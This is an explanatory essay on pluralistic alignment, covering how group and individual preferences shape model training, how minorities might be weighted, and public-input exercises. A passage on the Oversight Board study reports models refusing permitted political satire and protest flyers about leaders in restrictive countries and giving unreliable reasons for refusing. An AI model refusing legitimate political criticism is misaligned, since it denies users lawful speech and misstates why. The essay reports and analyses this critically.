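To find out how much more people vary than models, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, with four answers to choose from. One answer was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers chose the other three to express different values. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression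 (autonomy, tolerance, participation).

In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell in the secular-rational and self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

That figure overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. This also leaves little data on each person. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions. If these were split evenly, seven to each, a typical American's score on each dimension would rest on fewer than three choices. Scores based on so few choices vary widely even among people with identical tastes. Noise and selection don't explain all the variation, though,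 because Zhang and colleagues still found many people on the survival side when they included the default answers.

There is stronger evidence that the usual candidate answers leave out values some people want. Developers normally have a model write each candidate independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this, 30% of sets of four contained an answer expressing survival values and only 15% contained a traditional answer, so people who wanted a traditional answer could not choose one in the other 85%. Increasing the randomness of the model's word choice did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

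They remedy this by having one model write all four answers together, with an instruction that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn a preference from such sets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played a labeller who always favoured one of the four values, and Llama models learned from its choices on PRISM's prompts. The table shows how often the 70B model tuned with DPO expressed the target value more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means training changed nothing.

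| Value the labeller favoured | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using varied answers from a single model made a large difference, but drawing answers from 21 models instead of one added little. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning also improved with varied answers. The exception was a smaller Llama that was given ten examples in its prompt instead of being trained, and it did not move towards survival values at all. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to learn a preference from varied answers. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, the experiment doesn't show that real people who hold these values would be happy with the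 tuned model.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid labellers in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of the 27,172 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide.

The survey gives less support to the idea that countries want different models. The spread of choices was much the same in all five countries, and the two dimensions, which separate countries well in the World Values Survey, did not separate them here. Noise cannot easily explain this, because it largely cancels out across 3,000 people per country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary and unpolitical to bring out national differences. Countries did differ noticeably in how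 often people took Llama's default answer, from 35% in India to 61% in the US. This may reflect values, but it may equally reflect translation quality or a taste for a certain style.

### What one group's feedback does to a model

Differences in how people rate answers may not carry over to a model trained on those ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examined both the ratings and the models tuned on them. Its 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. Some of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering.

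Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, where they normally describe odds. On that reading, a man would have a 45% chance of rating an answer above a given point on the toxicity scale if a comparable woman had a 50% chance. The regression also included country of residence, but Ali and colleagues do not list it among the significant predictors.

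They then used each group's ratings to tune separate copies of seven models and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results. They also varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method. In the table, a difference of 0.05 is about five percentage points, and a negative number means less toxicity.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
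| Liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority verdict | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | +0.055 |

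The choice of raters changed the models measurably, but some choices that look purely technical changed them more. Black and conservative participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, so they may mean something different by the term. A model that learned their standard could score lower with GPT-4o-mini because GPT-4o-mini applies a different one. The scores are therefore not evidence that white or liberal raters give better feedback on emotional awareness.

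Training on all the ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority verdict and 0.039 for training only on answers on which every rater agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, although requiring agreement also removed most of the data, since raters differed on 85% of the answers. Replacing each answer's ratings with their rounded mean worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229). Even when all the ratings were kept, they were pooled, because training did not use information about who gave them. The experiment is a good argument against reducing several ratings to a majority verdict, but it does not show that any particular group was better served.

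GRPO, the weaker method here, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Zhang and colleagues found that, with varied candidate answers, GRPO did better than DPO for some values and worse for others, so the large gap may be specific to this setup.

### How little a group label says about one person

Members of the same group often disagreed with each other in this study. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they used for training.

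*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example of what such numbers can conceal. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found an angry online comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. All the men chose one of two neighbouring points near the middle of the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. The mean rating was the same for both sexes, but the women disagreed too much for any single rating to represent their view. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all".

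Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much a group label helps predict individual judgements in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They used about 112,000 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans, roughly 22 per person. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same shared components but assigned people to groups at random.

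Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using no groups or random ones. For women's ratings, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real ones and 62.4 with random ones. The test was demanding because the models already had about twenty judgements from each person, which may have contained whatever the group label could add. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can help as a starting guess when nothing else is known about someone. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which raters' past judgements or stated values predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did.

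Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from group membership. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in judgements of sexism to differences between the tweets, and the remaining 8% to demographics and unexplained error together. But it reports that the odds of raters from Africa calling a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of other raters. If other raters had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, African raters would have about a 6% chance. These results can both hold if African raters made up only a small part of the sample, since a small group adds little to the total variance even when its views differ sharply from everyone else's.

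If group labels predict so little about individuals, we should not expect a model to do well when told to answer as a member of a group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, comparing the predicted spread of ratings in each group with the real one. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved predictions towards majority groups and away from minorities, defined as groups that earlier research had found models to disadvantage. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two attributes in a profile made it worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also found that adding more attributes can reduce agreement with human raters. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead predict answers to opinion surveys by having the model generate several viewpoints for each group.

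### Which topics divide groups

These studies mostly found group differences on the same subjects, although none compared the same populations across the full range of subjects. In PRISM's survey, most participants rated it highly important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with means between 86 and 89 out of 100. For whether a model should reflect their values, the mean was 54 and answers spread across the whole scale. People who agree that a model should be factual can still disagree about the facts.

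Countries differ most clearly on religion, sexuality and national feeling. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions rest on questions about the importance of God, the acceptability of abortion and homosexuality, and national pride. In the YouGov survey, which used the same dimensions with everyday requests, the differences between countries almost disappeared. What people want from a model may therefore depend more on the subject of the conversation than on their nationality.

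How offensive people find a comment depends on whom it targets. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic comments more toxic than other raters did. Their own dataset covered all kinds of toxicity, and they expect group labels to be more useful when the comments are about those groups. Ali and colleagues found a gender gap on material chosen for its connection with gender, which fits this expectation.

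People also disagree about practical qualities. Ali and colleagues found that raters disagreed about helpfulness slightly more often than about sensitivity (86.2% of answers against 84.5%), and that people in their fifties found the answers much less helpful than the youngest participants did. But helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity, so most disagreement about clarity and correctness probably comes from differences between individuals or from rating error.

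Groups also overlap in what they ask about. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening messages into 22 topics and found that identity had some influence on the choice of topic. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But most clusters of similar messages came from a demographically mixed set of people. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Individuals' ratings still differed when the question was the same.

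### When a population is the right unit

Knowing a person's group can be nearly useless for predicting their choice but still matter a great deal for a decision that affects the whole group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group prefer answer A to answer B, guessing a person's choice from their group alone will be right 60% of the time, and group membership will account for just 4% of the variation in choices. Yet most people in one group want A and most in the other want B, so a developer who must give each group a single answer should give them different ones, although 40% of each group will get the answer they did not want.

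When an assistant has a history of someone's choices, aligning it to that person is better than aligning it to a population they belong to. For toxicity, about twenty judgements from one person seem to be enough to make a demographic label redundant, and a label also risks stereotyping them. Populations are useful when there is no such history, or when a government, school or company has to choose one model for many people. Even then, country is not necessarily the best way to divide them. Country explained little on everyday requests in the YouGov survey, and it mattered less than sex, politics or ethnicity on the gender-related material.

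Developers also need group labels to check their results, even if they train on individual data. Kirk and colleagues found that the model chosen by 100 white Americans had a slightly higher average rating but left other Americans worse off. Without a record of ethnicity, they could not have seen that other Americans were worse off.

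## When should a group's preferences count for more, and who decides?

OpenAI proposed giving extra weight to minority groups that a text disproportionately affects, but did not say how much weight or relative to what. Developers can weight a group's judgements more heavily for two different reasons, only one of which needs a moral argument.

In a hypothetical town, a fifth of residents belong to a small religious community, and visitors to the library often ask its AI assistant about the community. The assistant can give either of two accurate answers. Answer A is lively and opens with the community's unusual burial customs and its rule against marrying outsiders. Answer B begins with what members believe and uses those beliefs to explain the customs. As with the two groups in the earlier example, outsiders choose A 65% of the time and members choose B 95% of the time. Members care more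 because neighbours, teachers and employers who read the answer may treat them according to it.

### Correcting a sample and weighting by stakes

Suppose a group's members make up 20% of the people affected but only 5% of the labellers. The developer can correct for this by weighting each member's judgement by 20/5 = 4 and each outsider's by 80/95, or about 0.84. Pollsters make the same kind of correction when too few young people answer the phone. It estimates what the pooled judgements would have been if the labellers had been a representative sample of the people affected, without treating anyone's preferences as more important.

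Weighting by stakes goes further and deliberately gives members more than their share, because they have more to lose. In the last row of the table, after the correction, a member's judgement counts twice as much as an outsider's.

| Weighting | Members' share of the total weight | Weighted share of judgements for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 62% |
| Sample correction | 20% | 53% |
| Sample correction, then double weight for members | 33% | 45% |

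The correction narrows A's lead but doesn't remove it. B then wins only if a member's judgement counts for more than 1.33 times an outsider's. A developer who has corrected the sample can therefore truthfully claim to count everyone equally and still give the community the answer it dislikes.

A developer can check a sample correction against a census, but the correction has practical limits. In a team of 40 labellers, the size of InstructGPT's, a group that makes up 5% has only two people, and giving their judgements four times the weight also magnifies their mistakes. The correction also assumes that members who take labelling work resemble the rest of their community, which is doubtful if the work attracts young, fluent English speakers.

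### The case for extra weight

The argument for weighting by stakes has four premises: the text affects the group's members more than outsiders; people with more at stake have a stronger claim to influence; members know better than outsiders what harms them; and a majority's mild preference should not outweigh a serious harm to a few. All four are plausible in the library example, but each is open to objection.

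An outsider who gets answer B misses a little entertainment, while a member whose employer has read answer A may miss out on a job. Others are affected too, including members in other towns, former members and anyone thinking of marrying into the community, and it is hard to say where to draw the line. Where the developer draws it makes a large difference to how much extra weight members need. If the developer counts the whole country, where members are 1% of the population, a member's judgement has to count for 33 times an outsider's before B wins. Even without an exact boundary, it is clear that people whom a text describes usually have more at stake than people who are merely curious. That justifies consulting them, but it doesn't determine exactly how much their judgements should count.

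The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended the second premise in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. But a group may have a great deal at stake in something it should not get. For example, the community might want the assistant to slander a rival sect or hide the fact that families cut off daughters who go to university.

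A similar conflict came up in *CoVal*, an OpenAI project in which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people what a good answer to a contentious prompt should contain. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants gave positive average ratings to a respectful tone and to leaving out unrequested moral commentary, but also to pointing out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The researchers' four-item summary includes both a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. That is a sensible compromise, but the method gave no extra weight to women in rural Senegal, who have the most at stake.

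Those who favour giving a group's preferences extra weight can reply that the weight should protect members' interests, not every wish they have. Members' fear of discrimination would count for more, but not their dislike of a rival sect. I find this persuasive as ethics, but it hands the decision to whoever judges which preferences are acceptable.

Members know things that outsiders don't, perhaps that a harmless-looking word is an insult, or that neighbours use a particular story to mock their children. But the community may be divided. Its elders might like answer B because it presents their teaching as everybody's belief, while younger members find it misleading. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within every group whose ratings they used for training, so a single spokesperson is a poor substitute for a sample. Doubling the community's weight also doubles the weight of the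 majority inside it. A developer can ask many members, record how they split, and look for subgroups with stakes of their own, such as the daughters, but then faces the same question of whose preferences should count for more within the group.

Knowing what hurts them does not give members authority over the facts. If a court convicted the community's treasurer of fraud, the conviction remains a fact even if 95% of members vote against mentioning it. Members' preferences should get extra weight only in choices among accurate answers, such as which name to use for the community, what to explain first and how much space to give a scandal. A description can still mislead through its selection of true facts, so someone other than the members has to check for that.

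### Ratings invite exaggeration

The remaining premise, that a mild preference should not outweigh a serious harm, depends on knowing how strong each preference is. Votes don't record this, as the earlier example showed. Ratings can, but people can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose five residents rate their preference on a scale from −10 (strongly for B) to 10 (strongly for A). If everyone answers honestly, four outsiders say 2 and a member says −5. The total is 3, so A wins. If the member says −10 instead, the total is −2 and B wins. The outsiders may then learn to say 10, which brings the total to 30. Once everyone exaggerates as much as the scale allows, the ratings contain no more information than votes, and the majority wins again.

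Under the scoring rule in *CoVal*, one enthusiast's criterion can count as much as a criterion that many people support. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which only they rated. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's contribution to an answer's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person adds and rates 10 therefore contributes 10 × 1 = 10, the same as a criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a diagnostic tool, so their participants had little reason to exaggerate, but an organised group would have good reason to do so if a company trained a model on such ratings.

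Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what such rules look like for language models, assuming that each person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Under that assumption, a strategyproof rule amounts to offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours and giving them their favourite. The menu may depend on what other people report but not on what that person reports, so lying cannot get them a behaviour they like more.

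One such rule holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. Another, called random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. If every outsider leans towards A and every member towards B, the library's assistant would have an 80% chance of always answering A and a 20% chance of always answering B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same expected effect without a lottery, in this case by answering B a fifth of the time. A minority therefore gets a share of the answers instead of losing every vote.

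Neither rule lets people gain influence by reporting stronger feelings, but neither distinguishes a serious harm from a mild annoyance, which is a problem for weighting by stakes. The sensible solution is to set the weights before anyone votes, using outside evidence such as records of harassment or discrimination. Giving each member's vote a fixed weight of 2 gives members no reason to lie about their preference between A and B, though it does give other people a reason to pretend to be members.

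### How much should one person count?

Giving each person equal weight can mean two things, which can lead to opposite results in the library. A wins with 53% if each person gets an equal vote. But if each person's welfare counts equally, as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held, B may win, as in the earlier example, because members lose much more from A than outsiders gain.

The economist John Harsanyi gave this view a formal basis in 1955. He showed that if a society's preferences over risky outcomes are consistent, and it is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the notation of Wojtowicz and colleagues, who build on his theorem, the quantity to maximise is

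w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N·u_N

where u is a person's utility and w is that person's weight. The theorem does not fix the weights, so counting everyone equally is a separate moral choice.

In the formula, a person with a lot at stake already has a large difference in u between the two answers, so a utilitarian who can measure utility would count the same harm twice by also raising w. For a utilitarian, extra weight makes sense mainly to correct for votes, which don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proportional view differs because it concerns how much power people should have over decisions as well as how much welfare results.

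Other philosophers give priority to people who are badly off. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic and social inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, but researchers now apply the idea to language models as the maximin rule. Derek Parfit defended the milder view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that the worst-off do not have absolute priority.

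Applying maximin to the library requires deciding what "worst-off" means. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a baseline in which the model chooses between the answers at random. Leaning towards A then puts members below the baseline and leaning towards B puts outsiders below it, so under maximin the model should give each answer half the time. This seems wrong, because it treats outsiders' lost amusement as a reason to keep exposing members to discrimination. If the measure included people's lives outside the library, members might well be the worst-off group, in which case maximin would favour B.

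A limit on harm avoids some of these problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping every person's or group's loss below a set amount. Suppose members are 10% of the town instead of 20%. With the score gaps from the earlier example, average welfare then favours A by 0.26 points, but always giving A leaves each member 1.47 points below the random baseline. If the developer sets the limit at half a point, the model can give A at most 67% of the time. Someone still has to choose the limit, but deciding how much harm is too much for anyone to bear seems easier than deciding how many amused readers make up for one lost job.

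In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles for alignment that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. One method he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. Residents who did not know whether they would be members might agree that descriptions must be accurate and must not needlessly expose people to contempt. Those principles would rule out both slander and hiding the treasurer's conviction. They might not settle the choice between A and B, which are both accurate, so the town would still need somebody to apply them.

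I think the most defensible of these positions for a general-purpose assistant is to set a limit on serious harm and keep questions of accuracy out of the vote. This protects small groups where they need it without requiring the developer to quantify everyone's stakes in every conversation.

### Asking the public

In practice, developers have made most of these decisions themselves, with a few attempts to involve the public.

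In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The roughly 1,000 participants, all Americans, voted on short principles for a chatbot and could propose their own. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organisers selected principles with support across these groups, so that a large group could not get one adopted on its own. Anthropic then trained a research model on the resulting list. In 2024, it added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. The change was modest, but public input had led a company to pay more attention to a minority.

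OpenAI consulted a more international group for *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English.

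The participants ranked the answers without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that the model had learned from data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from its training and not from the Spec. The average can also hide a small group that disagrees with the model more often. If 5% of the participants had agreed with it only half the time and everyone else 80% of the time, the overall figure would have been 78.5%.

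Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers used both their own reading of people's explanations and an automated process to turn these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences but rejected proposals to allow erotica and to allow political content tailored to particular people.

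OpenAI had a reasonable argument for making the final decision itself. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But this made the public's role advisory, and OpenAI did not go back to ask participants whether its proposals reflected what they had meant. It also focused on preferences shared across participants and left their disagreements for future work, so the exercise was least informative about cases like the library, where the majority and a minority want different things.

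*CoVal*, published in January 2026, examines disagreement in more detail, using ratings from the same participants. Its full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They also tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria thus describe the crowd's preferences better than an individual member's, as one would expect from any average of people who disagree. A developer could use the full version to find out where a minority objects, but the published scoring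 rule does not protect that minority.

### Adapting a model to a country

A company can also leave some decisions to each country. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens' language and culture, in coordination with the US government. It described the limits in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). At the time, it was testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

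In every deployment, OpenAI rules out some uses, including persecution, mass surveillance and the erosion of participation in civic life. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, it also says that local adaptation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. The boundary suggested for the library is similar, since members could influence the words the assistant uses for their customs but not whether it mentions a conviction.

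OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that local adaptation should never override anything above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Under this exception, ChatGPT may leave out an accurate statement that a country's law forbids. OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. That is much better than silent omission, but the promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products and not necessarily what other companies or governments build on its models.

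How much the exception matters depends on the country. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a reported plan to work with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would use the local Arabic dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and social values. The law and residents' values can differ. Most people who live in the Emirates are foreigners who cannot vote there, and many of them do not speak the dialect. A model adapted to Emirati law would follow the state's rules, whether or not most residents wanted them.

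### A government's preferences are not its population's

Models may already defer to governments without any such agreement. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). It asked them about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

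Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a permissive jurisdiction and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The Board counted evasive responses as refusals, such as a limerick with no criticism in it. A language model classified most of the responses, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 97% of the cases they checked.

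Three other prompts asked yes-or-no questions about a government or leader. Refusal rates for these prompts did not differ significantly between permissive and restrictive governments, but the answers did. Models were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments and that they should not protest against the restrictive ones. They usually justified the advice against protesting by the danger to the protester, not by any merit of the government, so the results do not show that the models favour authoritarian rulers. Warning somebody in Bangkok about the risk of arrest can be good advice, but that risk is a poor reason for a model to refuse to write a limerick.

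The Oversight Board sent all its prompts in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing laws against insulting the monarchy that it could not violate. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

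Each side of the comparison had nearly 2,000 replies to the requests for critical material, so chance in the models' wording can't explain a gap of 20 points. But the Board chose the ten jurisdictions deliberately, and five on each side is a small number. The two sets differ in more than their speech laws, including in how much English-language satire of their leaders exists for a model to learn from. The Board says it cannot determine whether the cause is training data, alignment methods, deliberate restrictions or some combination. Its results describe only the model versions it tested.

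The test also did not cover users in other places. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions, using 12 locations and 13 languages, and found that moderation varied substantially with location. So the Australian results may not be a good guide to what a user in Turkey would see.

These refusals expose a weakness in the argument from stakes. A limerick about the king of Thailand affects the king more than anybody else, and he may well object strongly. If stakes alone decided whose preferences count for more, he would have a better claim than most religious minorities. The argument has to rest on harms that people have a right to be protected from, and human rights law gives especially strong protection to criticism of rulers. The right of the library's community members to protection from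 discrimination therefore doesn't entitle their leaders to protection from criticism.

The Board did not ask what people in the ten jurisdictions wanted, so its study shows that refusals correspond to laws but not that models conflict with populations. Many Thais may sincerely want a chatbot to treat the monarchy with respect. It is hard to find out how many, because people who risk prison for insulting the king have good reason to express respect in a survey whatever they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. The same fear could affect a Thai labeller choosing between a critical flyer and a refusal. A developer who pooled such judgements, even from a perfectly representative sample of Thais, might train a model to reflect the law while believing it had learned the population's preferences.

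OpenAI's promise to flag legal omissions would not solve this problem, because a company cannot announce a restriction that its model has picked up without its knowledge. The Oversight Board therefore asks developers to publish government requests that affect their models' output and to test for restrictions nobody requested.

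## How can training give weight to a group or follow it?

A developer who has decided whose preferences should count for more can build that decision into a model in two ways. One is to train a single model whose answers are a better compromise between groups, which suits cases like the library assistant, where everyone reads the same description. The other is to train a model that can answer differently for different groups, which suits a tutor or a writing aid whose users never see one another's answers. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small models and often with simulated labellers.

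### Weights and juries

The simplest way to shift a compromise is to multiply each comparison's loss by a weight that depends on the labeller's group:

loss = −w(group) · log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

A comparison with a weight of 2 affects the scores as much as two ordinary comparisons, and comparisons can be weighted the same way in the DPO loss. In the two-group example, group 1 chooses A 65% of the time, and group 2, which makes up 20% of the labellers, chooses B 95% of the time. Pooled training picks A. If group 2 has a share s of the total weight, A wins 0.65 − 0.6s of the weighted judgements, so B ranks first once group 2's share exceeds 25%.

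The model switches abruptly from A to B as group 2's weight increases. With OpenAI's penalty strength, the ideal model from the earlier example writes A almost every time when group 2 has 20% of the weight, and B almost every time when it has 30%. To get A in two thirds of the answers, the developer would have to set group 2's share at 24.4%. Weights can change which answer the model usually gives, but they are a poor way to divide the answers between groups.

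A fixed weight for a group also applies to every prompt, even those about recipes and spreadsheets. To follow OpenAI's proposal on minorities, a developer has to decide which prompts concern which group and change the groups' weights accordingly.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for classifying toxic comments, makes this easier. They train a model to predict how each labeller would rate a comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, four of them from the group the comment attacks. The system draws matching labellers from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. In the two-group example, a jury with nine members from group 1 and three from group 2 would on average split six to six, and replacing one member of group 1 with one from group 2 would give B the lead.

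The designer can change the jury without retraining, so one jury can judge descriptions of a religious community and another can judge recipes. Outsiders can also criticise a list of jurors more easily than a number in a loss function. But the method needs several judgements from each labeller and a record of who made them, which pooled datasets lack. Gordon and colleagues built it to classify text, so a developer who wanted a chatbot to satisfy a jury would still have to turn the jury's verdicts into rewards for preference tuning.

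### Maximin training

Maximin training replaces someone's choice of weights or jury with a rule that the model should be improved for whichever group it currently serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that does not require knowing who belongs to which group, as long as the dataset records which judgements came from the same person.

The developer chooses how many groups to use and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each labeller to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, and trains each reward model on the choices of the labellers in its group. These two steps repeat until the groups stabilise. To tune the language model, the developer repeatedly calculates each group's average reward for the model's current answers, then makes an update that raises the reward of the group with the lowest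 average. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

What maximin recommends depends on where each group's scores have their zero, which Bradley-Terry training leaves open. Suppose the developer centres each group's scores on zero. Group 1 then gives A +0.31 and B −0.31, while group 2 gives A −1.47 and B +1.47. If the model must always give the same answer, maximin picks B, because the worst-off group then gets −0.31 instead of −1.47. If the model may vary its answer, an even split is best, as it was in the library example. Other zero points, which fit the labellers' choices equally well, lead to other results (the table leaves out the drift penalty):

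| Answer that scores zero in each group | If the model must give one answer | Share of A if it may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between A and B | B | 50% |
| The answer the group dislikes | Tie | 83% |
| The answer the group prefers | B | 17% |

The second row shows each group's gain over its worst outcome, and the third shows its loss compared with its best. Either could be a reasonable measure of fairness. A developer who uses the raw scores of separately trained reward models has chosen neither, and the "worst-off" group may simply be the one whose reward model happens to give lower scores.

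Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that pooled training can neglect a minority's preference even when satisfying it would take little away from the majority. The test is less informative about preferences that really conflict, because a review can be both short and positive.

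The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the labellers, who formed three pairs of groups with different tastes. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The clustering step put every simulated user in the correct group within four rounds.

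The researchers then tuned language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. These are the average win rates over the three pairs:

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
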